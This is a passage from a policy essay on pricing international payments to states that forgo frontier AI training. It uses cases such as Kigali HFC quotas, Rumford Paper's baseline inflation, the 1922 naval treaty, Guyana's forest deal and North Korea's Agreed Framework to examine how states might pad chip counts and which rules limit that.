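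Part of that room for growth comes from the allowance for HCFCs, which companies could not change by building HFC factories. China's HFC emissions had been rising since 2005, long before the amendment, so some of the new factories would probably have appeared anyway. The evidence so far is about capacity and motives, but a new factory raises the baseline only if it produces HFCs. Yearly output would be a better test, because padding the baseline should make production jump in 2020–2022 and fall in 2023.

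A chip baseline would be easier to raise in one way, because an installed accelerator would count even if it did little work. Three years' notice would also be enough to build most large AI data centres. Under Kigali, companies also had their own reason to pad the baseline, because they were competing for shares of a national quota. Each was better off expanding, even if its rivals expanded too and its share stayed the same. If a government passed part of its restraint payment on to chip owners, they would have a similar reason to buy more chips.

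### Paper mills that bought power they didn't need

China's refrigerant makers had to produce more for three years to raise the baseline, while some American paper mills needed only a few days to raise theirs. In 2007 the grid operator for New England paid large customers to use less electricity from the grid when supplies were tight. It measured each reduction against the customer's own baseline, calculated from its average load at each hour of the day, according to the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's (FERC) 2013 order against Lincoln Paper.

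Rumford Paper, a mill in Maine, had its own generators. The Sun Journal reports that the mill allegedly followed a consultant's advice to run them less for five days and buy more power from the grid. Suppose a mill needs 50 MW, and normally generates 40 MW and buys 10 MW. For five days it generates only 20 MW and buys 30 MW, and that 30 MW becomes its baseline. When it returns to normal generation, it appears to have cut its purchases by 20 MW.

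FERC's investigators concluded that Rumford also kept the baseline from changing much for over six months (FERC, 2013). Electricity customers in New England paid $3.3 million for reductions that never happened, and Rumford received $2.8 million of that. Rumford settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to JD Supra's *FERC Orders Civil Penalties and Disgorgement*. FERC found that Lincoln Paper, another Maine mill, had also inflated its baseline.

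The settlement included a $10 million penalty on top of repaying the $2.8 million. But Troutman Energy Report's *Rumford Paper Company Settles Market Manipulation Investigation* (2013) reports that Rumford was bankrupt and FERC accepted about $3.04 million in total, only about $200,000 more than the mill had gained. A company that expected to pay no more than this would expect to profit from the same manipulation unless it thought its chance of being caught was above 93%.

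The meters were accurate, and the mill really bought the extra power, just as a state padding its baseline really buys the chips. FERC could still treat this as fraud because American law bans market manipulation even when the readings are accurate. An AI agreement could include a similar ban, but someone would have to prove why a state had bought its hardware, and states have many plausible reasons to buy accelerators.

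The short baseline helped the mill because five days of extra purchases supported six months of payments. Borrowing chips for a single day's count could work the same way.

### Televisions in Indonesia

People do not always change what they own when a programme measures it. Many developing countries cannot check what poor households earn, so they use a proxy-means test, which estimates earnings from things that interviewers can see or ask about, such as the house and its contents. A family that owns a television looks richer and may lose aid, so it has a reason to hide the television or not to buy one.

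Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues tested this in an unusually large experiment, reported in *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests* (2020). Indonesia was about to interview 25 million households for a census that would determine who received aid. In randomly chosen provinces, the government added questions about flat-screen televisions and mobile phone SIM cards. Because the choice was random, the questions probably caused any differences that later appeared between these provinces and the others.

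Six months later, households in those provinces reported fewer televisions in a separate survey, though the difference later faded. Television sales did not change, and neither did SIM card ownership, whether measured by people's answers or by actual records. Some people apparently lied about their televisions, even in a survey that was not used to decide their aid, but few or none gave one up.

This randomised national experiment is the best evidence against the fear that measuring an asset will distort how much of it people own. It has sales data from across the country, while most of the evidence from the carbon markets comes from a few plants. The result also fits the break-even condition for padding. A family that goes without a television loses something it wants every day, and one question among many may have had little effect on its chance of receiving aid. Most families probably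 did not know how much the question mattered.

Unlike the Indonesian households, states would help negotiate the formula, and each could employ economists to work out how much one more accelerator would earn. States would also gain by appearing to own more, not less as the households did. A state would have to buy chips to pad its baseline, but it could rent them out or keep them for later, so padding may be a smaller sacrifice for a state than going without a television is for a family.

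The experiment is more encouraging for a formula that pays little per chip. If an extra accelerator earned a state $800 a year and cost $4,500 to own after rent, most states would probably behave like the Indonesian families and not change their purchases, though they might still exaggerate their declarations.

### Poverty scores in Colombia

Colombia gave each household a poverty score, and those below a threshold could receive benefits such as health insurance. The people who ran the scoring also learned the formula. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2011) examines how the distribution of scores changed over time.

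If nobody interferes, there should be about as many households just below the threshold as just above it. When local officials received the formula, a sharp jump in the number of households appeared exactly at the threshold. The jump was larger in places with more competitive elections for mayor, which suggests that politicians were helping voters to qualify. Before officials had the formula, local politicians had already arranged for more interviews around elections. Camacho and Conover also found signs that somebody had directly lowered some households' scores.

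Colombia's results are consistent with Indonesia's, because neither study found people changing what they owned. In Colombia the officials could change the record without buying or giving up anything, and they could work out from the formula exactly how much to change it. A government that declares its own chips and researchers would be in the same position as those officials. The risk is greater for researcher counts, which a government can change just by giving people new job titles, than for accelerators that inspectors can test.

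A payer could look for the same kind of jump in its own data. If it counted only clusters of at least 1,000 H100-equivalents, many clusters just above that threshold and very few just below it would be suspicious. The method would be far less useful for comparing states, because a few dozen are too few to distinguish a suspicious jump from chance. It also would not show whether owners had falsified their counts or actually merged small clusters.

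### Guyana's forest

All these programmes measured something that people already did or owned. Norway's 2009 agreement with Guyana is closer to a restraint payment, because Norway paid Guyana to preserve a large rainforest that the country had barely begun to clear. Guyana has one of the world's lowest deforestation rates.

The price depended on how much forest Guyana would otherwise have cleared. In a report based on analysis by the consultancy McKinsey, Guyana's government warned that farming could raise deforestation from less than 0.3% a year to more than 4%, according to the Center for Global Development. That higher figure was a projection of what Guyana could do, much like a minister's announcement of 100,000 accelerators.

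Norway and Guyana instead set a reference level for deforestation of 0.275% a year, and Norway paid $5 for each tonne of emissions that Guyana avoided by staying below it. Guyana's actual rate in 2010 was 0.056%, about a fifth of the reference level.

The payment depended almost entirely on the choice of reference level. OilNOW's *Guyana and Norway have set the standard* reports that Guyana earned $212.6 million for 2010–2015. The last column of the table gives a rough estimate of what Guyana would have earned under the other two levels, assuming it still cleared 0.056% a year and the payment was proportional to the clearing avoided.

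| Reference level | Yearly clearing avoided per million hectares | Payment for 2010–2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Projected clearing, 4% | 39,440 hectares | about $3.8 billion |
| Adopted level, 0.275% | 2,190 hectares | $212.6 million |
| Actual rate in 2010, 0.056% | 0 | 0 |

Norway would have paid 18 times as much for the same forest under the projection. It would have paid nothing under a baseline based on Guyana's actual clearing, although Guyana could have cleared far more. The adopted level was a political compromise between the two. A high level arguably suited both sides, because it gave Guyana more money and let Norway claim credit for more avoided emissions.

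For AI, this is an argument for measuring what a state could do instead of what it has done. A state with 50,000 accelerators and good researchers may never have trained a frontier model, so a baseline of past training would value its option to train one at zero. Counting the chips is more like counting the hectares of forest that Guyana could have cleared. But Norway could not have learned from a hectare count how much forest anyone would have cleared, and a payer could not learn from a chip count how much frontier training a state would have done.

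Norway also set stricter limits for reducing and ending payments. It calculated payments using a generous reference level of 0.275% deforestation, but according to the Norwegian government, they fell once deforestation rose above 0.056% and ended at 0.1%. Guyana therefore could not increase deforestation to the reference level and still be paid. A restraint payment could likewise be based on a generous estimate of what the state gives up, but end if the state carried out a single forbidden training run.

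Norway paid each year for the previous year's results, so Guyana could not take the money first and clear the forest afterwards. The two governments' *Joint Concept Note* also tied the payments to policies and safeguards. The same arrangement suits AI restraint payments, but it works only if the payer can detect a breach. Satellites can photograph the bare ground left by large-scale clearing, whereas a secret training run can take place inside a building that looks unchanged.

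It is hard to say how much clearing the money prevented, because Guyana's deforestation rate was already low and nobody can observe what would have happened without the agreement. If Guyana never intended to clear 4% a year, Norway was mostly paying a country like state B, whose minister only made a speech. But Guyana did have the forest, and a later government might have chosen to clear more of it. The same uncertainty would apply to any payment to a state with idle chips.

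A forest is also harder to enlarge before a baseline is measured than a stock of accelerators. Guyana could not have grown more rainforest before the agreement, though it could have cleared more to raise its historical deforestation rate. Trees do not become obsolete in five years, so Guyana did not face losing the option to clear its forest in the way that a state with ageing chips faces losing the option to use them.

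The price did not stay fixed either. The Governments of Guyana and Norway (2009) said in their memorandum that they would reassess the support once the United Nations had agreed on rules for reference levels. Guyana submitted its first reference level to the UN in 2014 and a revised one in December 2024 (Government of Guyana, *Guyana's Revised REDD+ Reference Level*, 2024). NICFI's *Historic breakthrough for the forest carbon market* reports that Guyana also found another buyer, the oil company Hess, which agreed to pay at least $750 million for 37.5 million carbon credits, or $20 each, four times what Norway had paid per tonne. A state with accelerators could also find another buyer, who might want to use them for training.

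## Arms agreements that priced what was already built

Norway could treat its forest deal with Guyana as an ordinary purchase because clearing the forest would not have given Guyana power over anyone. Frontier AI might give a state power over its rivals, so arms agreements are a closer comparison in that respect. In 1921–22 the main naval powers set limits based on the battleships they already had. They paid each other nothing, but they still had to measure what each was giving up, including half-built ships. In 1994 North Korea and Ukraine each accepted compensation tied partly to nuclear hardware or material that outsiders could count.

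### Existing strength as the yardstick

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building or planning bigger battleships. In November 1921 the US Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that they stop. The American plan, printed in Harding and Hughes's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1921), would cancel every building programme, scrap many older ships and set the size of each navy according to its existing strength. Strength would be measured by the tonnage of capital ships, meaning battleships and battle cruisers.

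The US Navy's planners had recommended basing the limits on each navy's needs. Douglas explains in *The Submarine and the Washington Conference of 1921* that their estimate of American needs would have required a bigger fleet. The Assistant Secretary of the Navy, Theodore Roosevelt Jr., rejected it and worked out the existing-strength rule with an admiral. Hughes later used the same argument against Japan, warning in a telegram published by the U.S. State Department that a ratio based on "general assumptions of national needs" would mean a return to competitive building. A claim about needs, like a declared AI programme, comes from the state that benefits from it.

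The plan treated unfinished ships according to how far along they were. Japan was to abandon eight ships that existed only on paper, and it received no credit for their tonnage. The plan listed seven others for scrapping at their full planned size, a total of about 289,000 tons. Of these, the battleship Mutsu was already afloat, four were under construction, and Japan had assembled material for the last two but had not yet laid their keels.

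The Americans used a different rule to calculate the ratio between the navies. According to Hughes's telegram in the U.S. State Department collection, they counted unfinished ships by how much of each had been built, so a half-built ship would presumably have counted as about half a ship. This resembles the earlier suggestion of crediting a chip order in proportion to the money at risk.

Naval officers from the three countries then checked the calculations. According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum by the Secretary of State of a Conversation with Ambassador Jusserand* (1921), they found no important difference in the figures but could not agree on whether unfinished ships should count. The table uses the tonnages in the American plan to show roughly how much this mattered. The last row assumes that the unfinished American ships were half complete on average and the Japanese ones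 a quarter complete.

| Ships counted | Japan's tonnage as a share of America's |
|---|---|
| Finished ships only | 63% |
| Finished ships, with Mutsu treated as finished | 68% |
| All ships, unfinished ones at full planned size | 56% |
| All ships, unfinished ones in proportion to work done | about 51% |

Japan wanted 70% of American capital ship tonnage, and the United States offered 60%. Hughes called this generous because the American count put Japan nearer 50%. Both sides could support their positions with accurate tonnage figures. A payer counting accelerators would face the same dispute over half-built data centres, and inspectors could not resolve it by measuring more carefully.

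### What Mutsu cost

The battleship *Mutsu* was on the list of ships to scrap, but Japan refused to give it up. Goldstein and Maurer (1994) report in *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* that Japan hurried to complete the ship so that the conference would have to accept it as finished. Japan was padding its fleet during the negotiations, as a state might pad its stock of chips.

Keeping Mutsu would give Japan two battleships of the newest type, and the other powers wanted to match them. The naval history site Navy General Board reconstructs the bargaining, much of which took place at Hughes's home in mid-December. The United States would finish two ships it had planned to scrap. Britain had no comparable ships close to completion, so it asked to build two new ones. It wanted very large ships, but Hughes limited them to 35,000 tons each.

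Japan therefore caused its rivals to add four ships by keeping one of 33,800 tons. In return, Japan scrapped an older battleship, the Settsu. Under the treaty text published by the UK Foreign Office (1924), the United States agreed to scrap two older ships once its new ones were ready, and Britain agreed to scrap four. The British government told Parliament that it had "no alternative" if the agreed ratios were to survive (Hansard, 1922).

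Britain's exchange showed the weakness of tonnage as a measure. It gave up four old ships totalling 91,500 tons for two new ones totalling no more than 70,000, so its fleet's tonnage fell. But Salmond (1922), New Zealand's delegate, expected in his official report, *Conference on the Limitation of Armaments*, that the two new ships and the existing battle cruiser Hood would be the most powerful warships in the world. The negotiators tried to allow for quality by asking whether a ship's design included the lessons of the Battle of Jutland in 1916. Arthur Balfour, who led the British delegation, argued that Hood's design included only some of them. States would probably have similar arguments about how many H100-equivalents their own chips are worth.

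Britain also got credit for ships it probably never meant to build. It had ordered four huge battle cruisers a few weeks before the conference. Navy General Board describes a consensus among historians that the orders were bargaining chips and that the Treasury did not intend to pay for the ships. The American plan nevertheless counted them as 172,000 tons, nearly 30% of the tonnage Britain was to scrap. State B, whose minister gave the speech about accelerators, could claim credit in the same way by placing some orders. Since nobody paid Britain by the ton, its orders seem to have gained it little beyond the appearance of a larger sacrifice.

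Japan eventually accepted 60% in return for keeping Mutsu and a promise from Britain and the United States not to build new fortifications or naval bases across much of the Pacific. Goldstein and Maurer judge that this left Japan dominant in the western Pacific despite its smaller fleet. The promise may therefore have been the most valuable concession in the bargain, although it was not part of the tonnage figures.

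### France's objection

The existing-strength rule was hardest on France. White (1969) explains in *The French Navy and the Washington Conference* that France had put its resources into the army during the war, which left its navy with obsolete ships and too little money. A baseline measured in 1921 would make that temporary weakness permanent. The American plan postponed the question of France and Italy, and by early December the French ambassador was worried that the other three powers would agree on a principle that harmed France.

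France asked for a ratio of 3.5, on a scale that gave Britain and the United States 5 each and Japan 3. Hughes refused to discuss national needs. *A Frank Statement*, a December 1921 newspaper report in Papers Past, reproduces the argument. The three largest navies were cutting their strength by about 40%, and the same cut would leave France with 102,000 tons, but Hughes offered 175,000. He added that without a treaty, Britain and the United States would soon have navies of a million tons, more than six times the size of France's.

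Aristide Briand, the French prime minister, gave way on capital ships but refused similar cuts to cruisers and submarines. Goldstein and Maurer think France's position was weak because it had no major building programme under way. If it had walked out, the other three would probably have reached a settlement without it. Existing strength was therefore a source of bargaining power as well as a yardstick, because the states with the most ships under construction could most credibly threaten to continue the race.

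Bargaining also changed the result in France's favour. Its 175,000 tons was 72% more than the strict rule allowed, and it could start building replacements in 1927, four years before Japan or the United States. Italy obtained the same terms by insisting on equality with France, although its existing fleet was about 38,000 tons smaller. Britain accepted eventual equality with the United States at 525,000 tons, although its remaining fleet was 16% heavier. France never accepted the principle, and in December 1929 it was still insisting that its tonnage should depend on its needs, according to a report held by Papers Past.

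A state that had paused its AI programme because of a war, a financial crisis or concern about the technology would be in France's position. A formula based on installed chips would pay it less than a rival that had kept buying, even though the agreement was meant to reward restraint. If the payer made an exception, other states would want one too. When the Netherlands asked for a large submarine allowance, Roosevelt warned that departing from the ratio would immediately cause trouble with France.

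### Oil and reactors for North Korea

The 1994 Agreed Framework between the United States and North Korea tied compensation to specific nuclear facilities. According to KEDO, the international consortium that carried out the deal, North Korea agreed to freeze a working 5-megawatt reactor, two unfinished reactors of 50 and 200 megawatts, and a partly built plant for reprocessing spent fuel. It also agreed to eventually dismantle the whole programme. In return, it would get two light-water reactors with a total capacity of about 2,000 megawatts and, until the first was ready, 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year.

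The *Agreed Framework*, as reproduced in the Peace Agreements Database, describes the oil as a way to "offset the energy foregone" because of the freeze. The amount roughly fits that purpose. A ton of heavy fuel oil contains about 11 megawatt-hours of heat, and a power station turns about a third of that into electricity, so 500,000 tons a year would yield about 1.8 terawatt-hours. If North Korea had finished all three reactors and run them 80% of the time, they would have produced 255 × 0.8 × 8,760 megawatt-hours a year, which is also about 1.8 terawatt-hours.

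But 250 of those 255 megawatts belonged to reactors still under construction. The working reactor alone would have produced about 0.035 terawatt-hours, so the oil was worth roughly 50 times the electricity North Korea could have been generating when the freeze began. Deliveries started in 1995, and Von Hippel and Hayes report that the full 500,000 tons was scheduled for the year ending in October 1996. The Agreed Framework compensated North Korea as if the unfinished reactors were complete, whereas Washington's naval rule would have credited only the work already done on them.

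Counting lost megawatts gave both sides a respectable reason for the oil, but the new reactors would have had almost eight times the capacity of the old ones, so they are even harder to justify as replacement energy. The main explanation is that North Korea's old reactors were well suited to producing plutonium for weapons, which concerned the United States far more than the lost electricity did. Spaniel's model predicts an offer that matches the value of the programme, and most of this programme's value was military. North Korea could also already produce material for a bomb, which put it near the stage at which Volpe finds bargaining leverage to be greatest.

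The freeze lasted about eight years. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance* describes how it ended. The first new reactor was due in 2003 but was unlikely to be running before 2008. In 2002 American officials accused North Korea of having a secret programme to enrich uranium, and KEDO stopped the oil shipments in November. In December North Korea announced that it would restart the frozen facilities, and it expelled the international inspectors at the end of the month. In January 2003 it said it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. KEDO never completed either reactor.

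This reversal was easier because the frozen facilities were still standing, whereas a state that left the naval treaty would have had to replace the ships it had scrapped. Enrichment also made it easier by offering a route to a bomb that did not depend on any of the reactors used to calculate the oil deliveries. A restraint payment based on domestic chips would have a similar gap if the recipient could rent accelerators abroad. A recipient that kept its own chips idle but intact could also switch them back on as soon as the payments stopped.

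### Uranium from Ukraine's warheads

In January 1994, Ukraine agreed with Russia and the United States to give up the Soviet nuclear warheads that were on its territory when it became independent. An annex to the National Security Archive's *Trilateral Statement* (1994) specifies the first exchange. Within ten months, Ukraine would send at least 200 warheads to Russia, and Russia would supply nuclear power station fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium, or at most half a ton per warhead.

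The highly enriched uranium in a warhead made a convenient basis for payment because Russia could dilute it into fuel for civilian power stations. Ukraine was to receive fuel equivalent to the uranium removed from its warheads, according to Brookings' *Getting Rid of Nukes*. Deseret News' *3-Way Pact Sets Stage for Ukraine Disarmament* reports that American officials estimated Ukraine's share of the processed uranium at about $1 billion, out of $12 billion for all the former Soviet nuclear states. Ukraine could not raise this figure by exaggerating how much it wanted to keep the weapons.

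The price was a salvage value. It covered what the nuclear material was worth as fuel for power stations, which has little to do with what a nuclear deterrent might have been worth to Ukraine. The United States also offered $175 million, but that was to help cover the cost of dismantling. One Ukrainian opposition leader called the deal a shameful surrender to American and Russian pressure.

Bargaining power affected payment even for the material that could be counted. Ukraine had already sent Russia its smaller, tactical warheads, which also contained highly enriched uranium. A 1994 document in the National Security Archive shows that the parties still had to negotiate how much Russia would pay for that uranium. Ukraine got firm terms for the warheads it still held, but only a promise of further talks about those it had already handed over. GovInfo's *Public Papers of the Presidents of the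 United States* (1994) records that the three presidents agreed to move warheads and fuel at the same time in the later transfers, which gave each side something to withhold if the other stopped.

No such exchange was possible for Ukraine's security. A US–Ukrainian statement in the same GovInfo collection promised assurances in a separate document after an earlier arms treaty took effect. The United States, Britain and Russia gave those assurances in Budapest in December 1994, but did not price them or specify what Ukraine would receive if one of the three violated them. Brookings reported that the exchange of warheads for fuel went fairly smoothly, but Russia seized Crimea in early 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022.

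A state that gives up frontier AI may also lose some protection against rivals that have it. A market price for the state's chips would leave out the value of that protection, as the uranium price did in Ukraine. The state might reasonably ask for more money or for military guarantees, and the payer could not work out from its chip count how much it should get.

### Where chips differ

In each of these agreements, the count worked best where the parties were replacing something ordinary, such as electricity or reactor fuel. It was much less useful for valuing power over other states, but it still narrowed the argument. Japan and the United States were disputing a range from about 50% to 70%, and neither could claim credit for planned battleships unless it had at least ordered them, as Britain had.

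Accelerators would be harder to handle in several ways.

| | Battleships, 1922 | North Korean reactors, 1994 | Accelerators, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 70 kept by five powers | 3 | Millions |
| Useful life | About 20 years | Decades | About 3–6 years |
| Ease of moving | Mobile but conspicuous | Fixed | Easy to ship in ordinary cargo |
| Civilian income | None | Some electricity | Often enough to cover the cost |

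Under the American naval plan, no country could start building a replacement until the old ship was at least 17 years old, so a count of ships made in 1922 would still be useful a decade later. A count of chips would go out of date much sooner. If the world's AI compute kept growing 3.3-fold a year, a state that owned all of it on the base date and bought nothing more would have less than 3% of the total three years later.

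The treaty also allowed some modernisation of old battleships, which the United States and Japan used to make their ships much more capable. By the early 1930s many American officers thought their battle fleet was better than Britain's, and British officials complained that the United States was breaking the rules. Better AI training methods could likewise make a fixed stock of accelerators more capable, without visible work that a rival could object to.

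Ships were also easier to track than accelerators. Negotiators could list every battleship by name, and the American plan barred countries from transferring warships to one another. A rule against transferring accelerators would need a register of millions of serial numbers.

The biggest difference is that battleships earned no income and cost a great deal to build and run. The United States had already spent $332 million on the unfinished ships it offered to scrap, but scrapping them would save the cost of finishing them. All three leading powers wanted to avoid that expense. In the payment formula, the cost of continuing, *C*, was so high that they could agree to stop without paying each other. Modern accelerators may be profitable, so a government that scrapped its chips would lose income as well as the option to build frontier AI. A payer could avoid most of this cost by letting the state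 keep serving customers, but only with the continuous monitoring of chip use described earlier.

Ukraine's uranium did not need that kind of monitoring because dilution made it suitable for power stations but useless for weapons, and reversing the dilution would have required an enrichment plant. There is no equivalent treatment that would leave an accelerator useful to customers but useless for training.

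The American naval plan proposed no limit on naval aircraft, a dual-use technology, because countries could readily adapt commercial planes for military use. Salmond regretted that the treaty restricted battleships but not the weapon that might become the greatest threat to them. Accelerators are more like those aircraft than like the battleship Mutsu, but they should be easier to limit because very few factories can make them.

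## Rules that make the baseline harder to inflate

Japan hurried to finish Mutsu because the conference might count finished ships. States that expect money for each accelerator could likewise rush to buy more. In the earlier example, state B spent $67 million to add 15,000 accelerators to its 5,000 for a year. It came out $83 million ahead because that one count earned it $1,000 per chip a year for ten years. A payer can make such inflation less profitable in several ways, each with a drawback.

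### A date that has already passed

The simplest rule is to count only the chips that a state had before anyone announced the scheme. Chips bought later don't raise the baseline, so the state can't increase its payment by buying more. The HFC-23 rule that admitted only plants with several years of past operation worked the same way.

While American fisheries regulators are deciding who may fish, boat owners have a reason to enter the fishery and build up a catch record. The regulators therefore routinely announce a "control date" and warn that fishing after it may not count. The date can precede the official notice. The Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Description of Control Dates for PFMC Fisheries* (2024) lists a date of 13 September 2006 for one groundfish fishery, although the official notice appeared only on 1 November. The National Marine Fisheries Service (2013) published a notice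 in late March with a control date of 1 March for trawlers in the western Gulf of Alaska.

The National Marine Fisheries Service's *Control Date for Qualifying Landings History*, a notice about squid, is meant to discourage speculative investment as well as entry. That investment is the closest parallel to buying chips. The same reasoning applies to boats already in a fishery. According to the Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Control date*, the council thought in 1998 that closing the period for catch records might prevent speculative fishing while it settled several disputes over allocation.

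These dates serve as warnings and do not commit the regulators, as the National Marine Fisheries Service states in a notice about a 2007 control date. That flexibility is useful to regulators, but it would weaken a base date for chips. If B thinks the payer may later choose a new date, it still has a reason to buy chips. At $1,000 per chip, B expects to break even if it thinks there is a 45% chance that the new date will include its purchase.

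Governments could reduce that doubt by announcing the date jointly when talks begin and writing it into the agreement later. The date might need to fall well before the talks, because proposals for AI agreements have been public for years and some states may already have anticipated a payment.

An early date also replaces one form of cheating with another, because a state could profit by backdating its invoices. Inspectors can test a chip themselves, but they would need delivery records and serial numbers to show that it arrived by that date. The chipmakers' sales records should expose most forgeries. Smuggled chips would be much harder to date, since their paperwork was already false.

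### When everyone keeps buying

A count taken on a fixed base date becomes less accurate as stocks grow. If compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, a stock growing at that rate will be sixteen times the original count after two years.

The base date also favours states that built early. Suppose the world has 1 million identical accelerators on that date and 16 million two years later. An early builder keeps pace with that growth, going from 32,000 to 512,000, while a late developer goes from 1,000 to 512,000. The payer could offer $1,000 a year per chip or divide $1 billion a year among states by their share of the world's chips. The table assumes that every country with chips joins.

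| Rule | Early builder | Late developer | Payer's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count fixed at the base date | $32 million | $1 million | $1 billion |
| Count updated after two years | $512 million | $512 million | $16 billion |
| Share fixed at the base date | $32 million | $1 million | $1 billion |
| Share updated after two years | $32 million | $32 million | $1 billion |

With either kind of fixed baseline, two states with identical hardware receive payments that differ by a factor of 32. France raised much the same objection in 1921, when a war had left its navy weak. Updating the baseline removes the difference but restores the incentive to pad it, because states expect the next count to include whatever they buy now. Surprise update dates would help only once or twice before states learned to keep their stocks high all the time.

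Updated shares encourage padding much less than updated counts do. One more chip earns $1,000 a year under an updated count but only about $60 under an updated share, because the payer divides the same $1 billion among 16 million chips. In the first example, a chip costs $4,500 a year to own after rent, so hardly anyone would buy one to earn $60. This protection depends on the budget. If the payer were dividing $100 billion, an extra chip would earn about $6,000 and padding would be profitable.

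Updated shares also penalize the restraint that the payer presumably wants. If the early builder stopped buying chips on the base date, its share would fall from 3.2% to 0.2% and its payment from $32 million to $2 million. The payment would also depend on purchases by countries outside the agreement, and on estimates of a world total that nobody knows exactly.

Both kinds of updating reward followers for catching up in hardware, which makes an agreement harder to keep. In Gan's model, a follower with as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months instead of 12 to catch up during a pause, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. A fixed count therefore seems better, provided the agreement also limits new chips. If stocks stop growing, the count goes out of date much more slowly.

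### Averages, discounts and caps

If the payer can't use a date in the past, it can make recent purchases count for less, for example by averaging several years. Suppose the payer uses a three-year average and B owns its 15,000 extra chips only in the last year. B's baseline then rises from 5,000 to 10,000 chips instead of 20,000. To get full credit, B would have to own the extra chips for all three years.

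Averaging disadvantages states that are growing honestly. If a stock doubles every six months, its average over three years is only 24% of its final size. The payer could correct for this by multiplying every average by four, but B would then earn more from its one-year purchase than under a single count.

A discount for recent purchases weights each chip by how long the state has owned it. For example, a chip could count for a third after one year, two-thirds after two and in full after three. For a state that keeps its chips, this has about the same effect as a three-year average, but unlike the average, it gives no credit for chips the state has sold. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) describes a similar effect in a pricing model by Bonatti and Cisternas. In that model, companies learn more about their customers from a score that gives less weight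 to recent purchases, because customers then have less reason to distort what they buy.

This discount is inaccurate because chips become obsolete quickly. A state with 10,000 three-year-old H100s and 10,000 new B200s has about 35,000 H100-equivalents, but the rule would count only 10,000. It gives full credit to the old chips just as they near the end of their useful lives.

A cap limits how much growth the payer will count, but it has to allow for honest growth, which is fast in this market. If the cap allowed the world's average growth of 3.3-fold a year, B could go from 5,000 chips to 16,500 in a year and receive credit for all of them. A cap on the total payment would be tighter, but it would mostly affect the states with the most chips, whose restraint is worth the most.

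The payer could also stop paying for any chip that the state later sells. B would then have to keep its extra chips until they wore out, instead of reselling them after a year.

The table compares these rules, using the first example's costs. The last column gives the yearly payment per chip above which padding is profitable.

| Rule | Extra chips counted | B's result over ten years | Padding pays above |
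|---|---|---|---|
| Single count | 15,000 | $83 million gain | $450 |
| Growth capped at 3.3-fold | 11,500 | $48 million gain | $450, up to the cap |
| Three-year average or discount | 5,000 | $17 million loss | $1,350 |
| No payment for chips sold later | 15,000 | $188 million loss | $2,250 |
| Base date before the purchase | 0 | $67 million loss | Never, if the date holds |

Averages, discounts and the rule against selling each make B own the chips for longer per dollar of payment, so they fail when owning chips costs little. At October's rent for an H100, the net cost of owning one was only about $600 a year, so a three-year average would raise the threshold from $60 to $180. A state that could rent out B200s at December's prices would make money by owning them for longer. In such a market, the payer has to rely on the base date, or on a cap that at least limits its losses.

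### Comparing chips, power and staff

Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that every verification tool is imperfect, so inspectors often need to combine several. To check a baseline, inspectors would therefore compare the number of chips with both the staff and the power supply.

Harack and colleagues note that governments can observe the broad outline of each other's investments in compute and power without anyone's cooperation. This gives the payer an independent figure to compare with what the state seeking payment declares.

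Combining checks helps most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose chip tests miss a certain fraud 20% of the time, power readings 50% and staff interviews 70%. If the failures are independent, all three miss it only 7% of the time. But if the state has staged the whole site for the inspectors, the same deception may defeat all three. The payer should therefore use records from different organisations, such as the chipmaker's sales, the utility's meters and the researchers' former employers.

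These comparisons make padding more expensive, because a state can no longer inflate its baseline with chips alone, but they cannot catch it. The main risk is that honest states with unusual programmes will look suspicious. The UAE's interest in automation, for instance, might wrongly cast doubt on its ratio of chips to researchers. A mismatch should therefore lead to an inspection rather than an automatic cut.

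Small sites are a harder problem. Harack and colleagues deliberately make pessimistic assumptions, including that developers will be able to spread training across many data centres with little loss of efficiency. If that assumption is correct, a payer could still save time by leaving small clusters out of the baseline, but it would have to watch them afterwards.

### Audits and money held back

Rumford Paper's settlement showed that repaying little more than the gain is a weak deterrent. If auditors catch a false claim with probability *p*, cheating remains profitable unless a state that is caught loses at least 1/*p* times what the claim earned.

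For dead chips in racks, a few random tests make *p* high, so repayment plus a small penalty would be enough. Fake researchers are harder to catch. In the earlier example, doubling a state's talent count was worth $640 million a year. If auditors had a one-in-five chance of detecting the fake researchers, the state would need to lose $3.2 billion, if caught, for each year of cheating.

Governments do not readily pay fines of that size, so the payer would have to withhold the money beforehand. In this example the state would have earned nothing without the false claim, so the payer would need to keep five years of payments in a blocked account. Honest states would have to wait too, and they would probably ask for more money because, at 5% interest, a payment that arrives five years late is worth 22% less. They would also worry that the payer might invent a violation to avoid paying, so an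 independent body should decide when a state loses the money.

A ban on selling the counted chips would be easier to enforce than a ban on padding the baseline, because auditors would only need to check that the chips are still there, not prove why the state bought them.

### Paying for chips handed over or kept under watch

All these rules leave the chips with the state. The payer could instead pay on delivery, testing each chip and then destroying it or moving it to a facility that other members control. Dead chips would fail the test, and the state could not return borrowed ones to their owners. A state that bought extra chips would be no closer to frontier AI after handing them over.

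If a chip costs $40,000 and the payer offers $50,000 for handing it over, any state can buy chips and make $10,000 on each. If the payer offers $30,000, states will hand over old or idle chips and keep the good ones. The payer can avoid both problems by offering the higher price only for chips that were in the country before the base date, identified by serial number. It would also need to limit new imports, or the state could spend the money on replacements.

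A smaller payment might be enough if the chips stayed in place under monitoring, because the state would keep its rental income. But Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot yet verify compliance with rules about computation in data centres, though they probably could after five years of serious effort. One scheme they describe needs special-purpose devices in data centres and a jointly verified facility that can check confidential computations without revealing them.

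They think agreements to pool resources can already be verified, which suggests a compromise. States could send their surrendered chips to a joint data centre for permitted research and receive a share of its computing time. For now, that would be safer than monitoring chips at home, because a state that left the agreement could not simply switch its chips back on. But states might be reluctant to run military or commercial work in a shared building.

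In one of Gan's examples, cooperation is sustainable for about 19 months, after which deterring a secret advance costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that period to about 32 months.

### How much weight to give a number that states can inflate

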